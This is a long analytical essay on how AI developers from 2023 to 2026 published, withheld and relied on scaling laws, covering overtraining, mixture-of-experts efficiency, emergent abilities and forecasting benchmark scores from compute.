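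Securing the weights protects a finished model but not a multiplier, which is often just an idea that an employee can remember after changing jobs. Rivals may also discover it themselves. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model unusually cheaply at the end of 2024, Amodei argued that the savings were roughly what the normal trend would have produced, and that American companies would soon match them through their own discoveries instead of copying DeepSeek's. If he is right, developers can stay close together even when they all keep their methods secret. However, he was arguing for export controls on chips at the time, and his case was stronger if DeepSeek's achievement looked ordinary.

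### Secret constants and a public trend

The laboratories have been much less secretive about whether scaling continues to work. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI announced that its forecast had succeeded but withheld the model's size. Its 2024 charts for o1, a reasoning model, again showed a scaling trend without the amounts of compute. Amodei writes that spending ten times as much might raise a model's score on important coding tasks from 20% to 40%, and that another tenfold increase might raise it to 60%. These round numbers are illustrative, but he is claiming that the next increase in spending will still be worthwhile.

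A company deciding whether to pay for a larger run mostly needs to believe that claim. It does not need another developer's constants, because it can fit its own. So the secrecy that began in 2023 did little to stop several companies from expanding at once. If anything, GPT-4 gave them a better reason to expand than the 2020 curve had, because they could try the product.

Secrecy about training details makes it harder for companies to build the same model, as several did after GPT-3 by training on 300 billion tokens. It also makes it harder to know how capable a competitor is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, GPT-4's report would encourage each team to estimate its own capability but would hide OpenAI's. If the rivals are bitter, a laboratory that publishes the scaling trend and hides its own capability can make the race safer than full disclosure would, but more dangerous than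 if nobody could forecast.

Public statements about the trend are also too imprecise to show when a rival will reach a given point on it. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that the technology's exponential growth over the previous three years had matched his expectations, give or take a year or two. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 4 in one year and 16 in two.

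## 2023 to 2026: the laws that open developers kept publishing

OpenAI and Google stopped disclosing the size of their largest models in 2023. But Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Ant Group let anyone download their models, and they published exact sizes, token counts and results from their own scaling experiments. These companies and outside researchers also worked on questions that the Chinchilla law had left open, starting with the cost of running a model after training.

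### Adding the cost of running the model

DeepMind's formula finds the cheapest way to train a model to a given loss. Once the model is in use, it needs about two more operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the calculation. A developer chooses the loss it wants and estimates U, the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime. It then looks for the N and D that reach that loss with the smallest total of

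6ND + 2NU

Both terms contain N, but only the first contains D, so the more people use a model, the more a developer saves by making it smaller and training it for longer. Researchers call this overtraining.

Suppose a developer wants a model as good as Chinchilla, whose loss is 1.97 under the corrected version of DeepMind's formula. The best size then depends on expected use:

| Expected use (tokens) | Best size (billions of parameters) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Total compute saved compared with Chinchilla |
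|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 1.3 | 18 | almost none |
| 1 trillion | 58 | 1.7 | 30 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 35 | 3.7 | about 110 | 26% |
| 100 trillion | 21 | 13 | about 620 | 60% |

At 10 trillion tokens of inference, the developer uses about a third more compute for training than DeepMind used for Chinchilla, and half as much for each token processed after training.

Counting money instead of operations favours even smaller models. A model generates its answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that generation uses 1% of a chip's capacity and training uses 50%. For a model of Chinchilla's size and 2 trillion tokens of use, they calculate that DeepMind's recipe needs only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative but costs 36% more money than the cheapest one. (They used DeepMind's printed constants, so their figures don't match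 the table exactly.)

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" reports training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter to check that small models keep improving with more data. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio tested only on the smallest model. But it fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted to ordinary ratios, so the last row of the table is too optimistic. A 21-billion-parameter model would probably need more than 13 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla.

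Meta increased the training data for its small models from 1 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to 2 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 15 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) puts the compute-optimal amount for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 200 billion tokens. Based on operation count alone, training on 15 trillion tokens would be the right choice only if the model went on to process about 190 trillion tokens in use. But if each generated token costs 50 times what its operation count suggests, fewer than 4 trillion generated tokens would justify it.

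Overtraining makes a scaling law less useful as a common guide. Two companies with the same budget and formula can now sensibly build models of very different sizes, because the best size depends on how many customers each company expects, and sales forecasts are private.

### Meta's fit for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) discloses most of the kinds of details about Meta's models that OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4. Meta trained the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

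Meta chose the size of Llama 3 405B using DeepMind's method of fixed compute budgets. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. The optimal number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.53, so the optimal number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.47. Meta extrapolated this trend by a factor of 3,800 to its full compute budget and got an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what it built.

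This comes to about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice DeepMind's ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 560 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. Under DeepMind's corrected formula, the losses of those two models differ by less than 0.001. Meta saw the same thing in its own data, where the parabolas became flatter as budgets grew, and concluded that small changes in the split between model size and data would hardly matter. The exact ratio, which researchers had argued about since 2022, therefore makes little difference to loss at this scale. It matters more for running the model, because the smaller one needs 28% less compute per token.

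A rival could more safely copy Meta's reported token count than use its printed formula. The formula is 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is training compute, and at Meta's full budget it gives 10.5 trillion tokens, not the 16.55 trillion Meta reported. Rounding explains much of the gap but not all, because even the largest values that round to 0.29 and 0.53 give only 14.3 trillion. DeepMind's printed constants had caused similar problems.

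Meta also tried to forecast a test score, on a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC Challenge. It did this in two steps:

1. It measured the loss on the correct answers alone, meaning how little probability a model gave them, and fitted a straight line relating this to the logarithm of training compute. The line used only the small scaling runs.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. Here it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the scaling runs.

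Forecasting from the probability a model assigns to the right answer avoids a weakness in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding, which worked only for problems that small models sometimes solved. Even a model that always picks the wrong answer assigns the right one some probability, and that probability can rise for a long time before the model starts picking it.

The forecast was only slightly too low, but ARC Challenge scores were easy to forecast. The finished Llama 3 models scored 83.4%, 94.8% and 96.9% in order of size, and GPT-4 scored 96.4%. A curve that levels off at the top was unlikely to be far wrong when scores were this close to the maximum. The second step also extrapolated less far than the first, because the largest Llama 2 model had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. Meta showed the forecast for this one test, after the run, so it is weaker evidence than a set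 of forecasts registered beforehand on tests where models still did badly.

### Better data changes the split

DeepSeek published its own scaling study in the 2024 paper on its first general language model, DeepSeek LLM. *ScalingFilter* (2024) reports that the study compared datasets of known quality and found that better data raises the exponent for model size. A developer that has cleaned up its text should therefore put more of any extra compute into parameters and less into tokens. If DeepSeek is right, no single split is best for every company, because the best split depends partly on the data each has collected.

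The size of this effect matters when a developer extrapolates a long way. Meta's exponent for parameters was 0.47, and Ant Group later found 0.54 for dense models on its own data. With 100 times the compute, the optimal model would be 8.7 times as large under Meta's exponent and 12 times as large under Ant Group's. Differences in data quality could produce this gap, but so could differences in how the two companies ran their experiments. Data did not cause most of the larger disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind, if it caused any, since Porian and colleagues brought OpenAI's exponent down to 0.50 without changing the dataset.

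*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and co-authors, 2025) adds data quality to DeepMind's formula as a number, Q. The researchers added controlled amounts of noise to training data, found that loss changed predictably with Q, and concluded that a developer with better data can reach the same loss with a much smaller model. This is compatible with DeepSeek's result, because DeepSeek's exponent describes how fast the best model size should grow with the budget, not how large a model must be to reach a given loss. However, artificial noise is a crude substitute for real differences in quality, such as the difference between a textbook and an advertisement, and a company has no standard scale for measuring the Q of its own web pages.

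In practice, companies find a good mixture of training data by experiment. Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would perform on it, and then tested the best candidate on a larger model. The final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

Small experiments can mislead developers choosing a data mixture, because the best mixture changes with the training budget. In one example from *InfoLaw* (2026), a 1.2-billion-parameter model learned more from the top 5% of web pages, as ranked by an automatic quality filter, than from the top 20%. The paper's fitted law predicts that a more varied mixture works better for larger models and budgets. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an earlier paper on models that handle images and text, explains why.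 The best data is limited, and a model that has already seen it several times gains more from new material of lower quality. In *InfoLaw*, an ordinary scaling law fitted to the first three points for each mixture clearly failed to match the later points.

Meta found that a gain on a small Llama 3 model did not carry over to a much larger one. Finishing the 8-billion-parameter model's training on mathematics problems raised its scores on two mathematics tests by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the same treatment had a negligible effect on the 405-billion-parameter model.

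### Laws for mixture-of-experts models

Meta made Llama 3 405B a dense model rather than a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Ant Group chose mixtures of experts, which DeepMind's formula doesn't cover because it has only one variable, N, for the number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has a total number of parameters and a much smaller number of active ones, which it uses for any one token. Neither number alone is enough to predict how good the model will be.

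Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to find out what makes mixture-of-experts models more compute-efficient than dense ones. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the mixture-of-experts model needs half the compute. This is a compute multiplier of the kind Amodei described without giving details, and Ant Group published a recipe for it.

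The most important setting was the share of experts that work on each token. The team kept the computation per token constant and changed the number of experts to choose from, so that the active share ranged from 100% down to 0.8%. Loss kept falling as the share shrank. Expert size also mattered. When the team divided the experts into smaller ones while keeping their total size fixed, loss first fell and then rose, so an intermediate size was best.

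With experts of the best size and a budget of 10^22 FLOP, the fitted law comes to roughly

leverage ≈ (A + 0.016)^−0.65

where A is the active share. (This takes the law's logarithms to base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, which reproduces the paper's own predictions.) An active share of 7.8% gives a leverage a little under 5, and a share of 3.1% gives about 7. The constant 0.016 makes the gains shrink as A approaches zero. Leverage also grows with the budget. At an active share of 3.1%, ten times the compute raises it by about a quarter.

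The best split between parameters and training tokens also changes. Under Ant Group's laws, the best dense model for a budget of 10^22 FLOP has about 9 billion parameters and trains on 180 billion tokens, or 19 tokens per parameter, close to DeepMind's ratio of 20. The best mixture of experts with a 7.8% active share has about 5 billion active parameters and trains on 320 billion tokens, or 62 per active parameter. A company that switched to this design but kept DeepMind's ratio would train on far too little text.

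Tian and colleagues then tested the law outside the range they had fitted. They predicted a leverage above 7 for Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better scores, using about a seventh of the compute.

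A sevenfold saving equals about 17 months of growth in compute at the historical pace. However, Ling-mini-beta has nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model it was compared with, and all of them must fit in memory. The test run was also thousands of times smaller than Llama 3 405B's training run. By July 2025 the saving was no longer an advantage over the leading laboratories, if the leak about GPT-4's design was correct.

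Moonshot reached a similar conclusion at a much larger scale in the same month. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters out of about a trillion, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a technical commentary, Moonshot's experiments showed that adding experts at constant compute kept lowering the loss, so Moonshot used 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. Both models activate eight at a time. If Ant Group's law applied to Moonshot's model, that change would give a multiplier of about 1.2, the size that Amodei says every leading company regularly finds.

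### The reports of 2026

Open developers still disclose a lot, but the newest reports give sizes and settings more readily than laws. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the number of layers, the learning rates and the batch sizes of two models, and has no section on scaling laws. The token counts suggest that a compute-optimal formula did not set them:

| Model | Year | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) |
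|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 / 8 | 15 | about 1,900 | 7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 / 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 / 32 | 15.5 | about 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 / 13 | 32 | about 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 / 49 | 33 | about 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but was trained on almost the same number of tokens. Gopher and the smaller models in its family were also all trained on the same number of tokens, which came from GPT-3. DeepSeek more likely trained both models on about as much good text as it had, and accepted that the smaller one would be heavily overtrained.

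The last column shows how little training compute explains by itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a quarter of Llama 3 405B's training compute. It scored 90.1% on MMLU before any fine-tuning, against 87.3% for the finished Llama model, although each company ran its own test. A rival who put DeepSeek's compute into Meta's 2024 scaling curve would have expected a worse model than Llama 3 405B.

Moonshot AI announced *Kimi K3* (2026) in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 16 of 896 experts active. Based on its own measurement, the company claimed that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. The two releases were a year apart, so the claim falls between Amodei's older figure of 1.68 times a year and his guess of 4 times. At launch, Moonshot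 did not disclose the number of active parameters or the training data, so outsiders could not calculate the training compute.

A 47-page technical report followed. It covers scaling-law methodology, according to independent research notes titled *Kimi K3*. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot argues in the report that open developers had spent two years improving what models do after pretraining and had hardly scaled pretraining itself, with most models still at around a trillion parameters. If so, open developers had little reason to publish new laws for pretraining at larger scales, because they were not training at those scales.

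Some gaps in the public record concern the content of the training data rather than scale. Meta gives the proportions of its data mixture but names few sources. *Kimi K2* mentions generating synthetic text to get more out of the best human writing, but DeepMind's formula counts every token alike, so a developer can't use it to estimate the value of a rewritten page. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SKT, describes a 688-billion-parameter model that performs well after training on fewer but better tokens than its predecessor. There too, an outsider would need the data to repeat the result.

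Rivals also cannot rely on any one company to keep the published scaling laws up to date. Meta, for example, has moved from Llama to its Muse models, and the scaling law it fitted for Llama 3 is more than two years old.

### What one developer's fit is worth to another

The rough shape of these laws carries over between developers. DeepMind, Meta and Ant Group used different text, tokenizers and designs, but all found that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.47 and 0.54. A new developer that assumed 0.5 would not make a serious mistake, especially since the loss hardly changes near the optimum.

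The constants carry over much less well. Sardana and colleagues fitted DeepMind's formula to their own runs several times, each time including more of the heavily overtrained models. The estimated irreducible loss was 0.17 with only the ordinary ratios and 1.45 with all the runs, compared with DeepMind's published 1.69, although no property of language had changed between their fits. With only 47 runs, several quite different sets of constants can fit the data about equally well, so a company that borrowed one set to predict its own loss could be far off.

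Even findings about design may depend on who ran the experiment. Tian and colleagues at Ant Group found that experts can be too small, which contradicts an earlier study in which smaller experts were always better. The two teams define expert size differently. Tian and colleagues also found that the best size shifts when the router spreads tokens unevenly among the experts, so a developer with a better router might get a different result from both teams.

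For these reasons Meta and Ant Group ran their own experiments instead of using DeepMind's numbers. They and their rivals took mostly methods and designs from one another. Moonshot states that Kimi K2's architecture is similar to DeepSeek-V3's and that it derived the details from scaling experiments. Kimi K2 also used Muon, a new optimizer that had clearly beaten the usual one at equal compute in Moonshot's earlier tests. DeepSeek adopted Muon for its V4 models in 2026. This is direct evidence that rivals built on published work, and there is no such evidence for the closed laboratories. However, Muon came from outside both companies, and DeepSeek could have found it without Moonshot's help.

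The resulting models are similar. Kimi K2 activates 32 billion parameters per token, SKT's A.X K2 33 billion and DeepSeek-V3.2 37 billion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from November, describes a smaller model that activates 23 billion out of 375 billion. All four activate between 3% and 6% of their parameters, well above the 0.8% at which Ant Group measured the lowest loss. Memory limits and the difficulty of running very sparse models probably keep every developer from going that low, so shared hardware constraints may explain as much of the similarity as the published papers do.

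## 2022 to 2026: whether lower loss told anyone which abilities would arrive

A scaling law predicts only a larger model's loss, but a company about to pay for that model wants to know what it will be able to do. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how well loss predicts abilities.

### Abilities that appeared at a threshold

Ganguli and colleagues argued in February 2022 that lower loss did not show which abilities would arrive. Besides three-digit addition, they cited MMLU, a test on which guessing scores 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. They also cited a Google model that wrote programs. The share of its programs that solved a given problem hardly changed over two orders of magnitude in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when Google doubled the model from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

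Ganguli and colleagues also showed that an ability can go unnoticed because nobody tests for it. They gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for this risk. They think nobody should use a language model for this purpose. A forecast of the model's abilities would probably have left this ability out, because nobody had planned to measure it.

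Four months later, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave such jumps a name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the small models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases, including these:

| Ability | Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
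|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

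The last row shows that even a leading laboratory struggled to foresee these results. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the word-meaning test. OpenAI suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

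These thresholds depend on the model as well as the ability. LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP to do arithmetic that GPT-3 managed at 2.3 × 10^22, a difference of about 13 months at the historical pace of growth in compute. Training models to follow instructions made Google's models worse at 8 billion parameters and better at 68 billion, but another team soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different type. A rival could use the table to see what other companies' models had achieved with a given amount of compute, but not to reliably predict how much its own would need.

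Some of the abruptness also comes from having so few models to compare. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see whether three-digit addition improved suddenly or gradually in that range.

### Ten steps, scored all or nothing

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, replied that apparent jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of score. A model's chance of getting each token right can rise smoothly while its score on a test that gives credit only for perfect answers stays at zero, then rises sharply.

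Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its success at one step doesn't affect the others. With accuracy p on each step, it completes the task with probability p^10:

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

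On a task with ten independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 65% looks like almost no progress to someone who scores only finished tasks. Raising it from 80% to 95%, an improvement of the same size, raises the share of tasks finished from about 11% to 60%.

Real arithmetic behaves in a similar way. According to Quanta Magazine, the three Stanford researchers rescored addition problems and found that larger models got more of the digits in the right sequence, well before they could reliably get the whole sum right. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, as an example of a suitable score. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

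Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answer for six of their emergent tasks, and found that it improved in small models whose test scores were still close to chance. They added that this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise. OpenAI used the same idea to forecast GPT-4's coding score, and Meta to forecast Llama 3's science score, both from quantities that improve before the score does.

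A smoother measure is of limited help to a planner because customers pay for finished tasks. If a developer predicts 95% accuracy on each of a task's ten steps and could be wrong by two points either way, its forecast for the whole task runs from 48% to 74%. With 100 steps, the same error gives a range from 0.07% to 5%. A good forecast of each step is therefore least useful for predicting results on long tasks, which would be worth the most to automate.

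### Jumps that survived better scoring

Wei and colleagues pointed out that many of the jumps they had reported came from multiple-choice tests, where there is no chain of steps to complete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models at different stages of training on two such tests, MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval. It used the probability the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Both measures are continuous, but like plain accuracy, they started to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

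Scaling laws predict loss, so a developer that knew the loss threshold at which an ability appears could estimate how much compute it would need to cross it. But researchers found these thresholds by examining models that had already crossed them. The loss curve does not show where the threshold lies for an ability that no model yet has.

A threshold measured at one company may not apply at another either. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes 2025 research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models with the same pretraining loss had the same capabilities, even with different architectures and tokenizers, provided that the pretraining data was the same. Competing companies don't share their data. A developer can therefore measure how loss relates to ability in its own small models and apply the result to its own large one, but a rival that copies the relation from a paper will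 have trained on different data.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested. For someone planning a training run, though, whether an ability's underlying growth is smooth matters less than whether anyone can predict when it will become useful, which has to be judged by how well actual forecasts have done.

### Forecasting from other developers' models

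Test scores can't rise above 100%, so forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line to scores plotted against compute. Owen (2024) fitted such curves to public models from several developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that models differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a single curve treats a well-trained small model and a badly trained large one as points on the same trend.

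Ruan and colleagues tried to separate efficiency from ability. They collected 77 pretrained models from 21 families, a family being a set such as the three sizes of Llama 2, with scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then looked for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. If S stands for a model's position on these combined scales, they propose

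S ≈ θ·log(C) + ν

log[E/(1 − E)] ≈ β·S + α

where C is training compute and E is the error rate on some harder task. The numbers θ and ν belong to the model family and describe how efficiently it uses compute. β and α belong to the task and are the same for every family. Within each family, the main scale rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

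Ruan and colleagues had enough models to fill the gaps that a single model family leaves. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could fit using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also report using models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict precisely how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over many actions.

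That is impressive, but a rival could not have made the forecast before GPT-4 existed. Because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute, the method uses GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict its scores on harder ones. To start from a compute budget instead, a rival would need θ and ν for OpenAI's models, and these depend on methods that OpenAI keeps secret. A company could estimate both for its own model family, so the approach is more useful for planning its own next model than for anticipating a rival's.

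Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with pretraining loss and found that a linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. The remaining 61% of cases would include any tasks that follow a different regular curve, so that figure probably overstates how often prediction is impossible. Even so, the result gave developers little reason to rely on a linear law for a task they hadn't checked.

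### The best score a budget can buy

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues asked what score a developer with a given pretraining budget can expect to reach after the further training that turns a raw model into a product. A company planning a training run would ask a similar question. The researchers used existing results for about 5,000 models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and tested another 2,400 models themselves. The models date from 2022 to March 2026.

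For each model they recorded the pretraining compute of the base model underneath it, since hundreds of people may have fine-tuned the same one. They then fitted a curve to the scores near the top at each level of compute:

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, L is the most that compute can add to that score, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. The fitting procedure penalizes the curve 49 times as heavily for falling below a model's score as for exceeding it by the same amount, so about 98% of models end up below the curve.

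Zhang and colleagues had a good reason not to use the best score at each level. One fine-tuned version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks and 48% on hard mathematics. The next best scores from models built on the same base were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish the cause, but note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated result may come from overfitting to the test or from leaked answers.

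To see whether the curves lasted, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and then one for each quarter until March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and compared it with the models of the next. The estimates for 10^24 FLOP below come from all the periods together:

| Test | Subject | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Curve from one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
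| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, a harder form of MMLU | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| BBH | Difficult tasks from BIG-bench | 70% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 54% | Kept moving up |

"Stable" means that the share of new models under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so no more than about 4% of new models beat a curve that 2% should have beaten. The error in the other direction could not have exceeded two points, because at most 100% of models can lie under a curve. This is a reasonable test of a ceiling, but it doesn't measure by how many points those models beat it.

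Knowing the compute helped, but less than the smooth curves might suggest. Across the six tests, the share of new models that fell under the S-shaped curve differed from the expected share by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The penalty used to fit the curves was about 21% lower for the S-shaped curve than for the flat line.

The tests also don't show what a leading developer needs to know, which is what will happen in a run larger than any before it. Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolating by comparing periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped. The models are also well below the frontier. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 is among the largest base models that appear often. If Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, as it did the 8-billion-parameter version, the training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third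 of the estimate for GPT-4. And each forecast covers only the next quarter, which is short compared with the time it takes to plan a major run.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a longer test by evaluating models themselves, including new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Some of these models were released a year after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. The old curves still lay above nearly all the new results. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the progress there came mostly from models with a lot of compute.

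Mathematics moved a long way. In a separate fit that used model size and date, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a 13-billion-parameter model went from 3% at the beginning of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it went from 15% to 52%. Some of both increases must be due to compute, because developers were training models of a given size on far more text, but compute can't account for the difference between them. Raw pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro and far below it in mathematics, so later training had much more to add in mathematics. (A check of 90 models for leaked answers to a 2025 mathematics contest found no clear sign of cheating.)

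The frontier models, for which there is much less data, show a similar division. Scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, did not. A rival in 2024 could have used pretraining compute to estimate roughly how much a larger model would know, but it would have badly misjudged progress in mathematics.

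Zhang and colleagues also found that only one broad scale of ability clearly rose with compute, while the next two were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues had generally found a straight-line relation with compute for all three. Both results could be right for the models studied, because Ruan and colleagues compared raw models within families, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied the top performers in a mixed population of fine-tuned models. The mixed population is the more realistic case for a company that can see its rivals' models only as finished products.

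### What a rival could have known in advance

Average scores were the easiest to predict. A company that knew its budget and training recipe could expect a larger model to do better across a broad set of tests, and could roughly estimate the gain on tests of knowledge. Keeping these predictions up to date takes fairly little testing. By choosing well which models to test, Zhang and colleagues recovered almost the same curves with about 20% of the budget needed to evaluate them all.

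Forecasting a particular ability depended on whether someone had already found a way to measure it and whether small models showed any trace of it. Three-digit addition would meet both conditions today, since a developer could count correct digits. Predicting criminal reoffending failed the first in 2022. Even when both hold, developers may adopt a new kind of training or architecture. Zhang and colleagues say this would show up in their method as a set of models above the old curve, so a planner would learn about it from models that had already used it.

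Predicting when an ability would arrive was harder still, because a developer would have needed to know the threshold for the ability, its own future compute and how fast better methods would lower the threshold. If its estimate of the threshold was off by as much as the gap between GPT-3 and LaMDA in arithmetic, the predicted date would be off by about a year, even with no mistakes about budgets or methods. For mathematics after 2024, a curve based on pretraining compute would have given a date that was much too late.

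### Acting alike without knowing

Developers could reach the same decision without predicting the same abilities, because many of them sell something whose value depends on average performance. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of a search engine. Its owner may not know which queries a better model will improve, but it earns money from all of them together, so a reliable improvement in the average is enough to justify the expense.

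Uncertainty about whether a larger model will have a valuable ability can itself lead rivals to train one. Suppose two companies could each spend $100 million on a larger run; the other figures in this example are invented. Both believe there is a 30% chance that models of this size will have some new ability, and that if one model has it, so will the other. The ability is worth $1 billion to a company that has it alone and $400 million to each if both do. A company that trains expects to gain $200 million after costs if its rival stays out, and $20 million if its rival trains too. Each therefore trains whatever the other does, although there is a 70% chance that both spend the money and get no new ability.

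The outcome depends on the figures. If sharing the ability were worth only $300 million to each company, the second to enter would expect to lose $10 million, and one of them might sensibly wait. Neither company can use a published scaling law to check the 30%.

Rivals can also wait for someone else to remove the uncertainty, as several seem to have done with GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues list the models of similar size that followed it, from AI21 Labs in Israel; Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China; Naver in Korea; and DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with Nvidia. They suggest that large models appealed to institutions partly because they could help recruit researchers or serve national pride, and neither benefit requires knowing exactly what the model can do.

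## 2024 to 2026: weaker returns from pretraining and the turn to reasoning

In November 2024, three news organizations reported within a week that leading developers had trained larger models and got less from them than they had hoped.

### Orion, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

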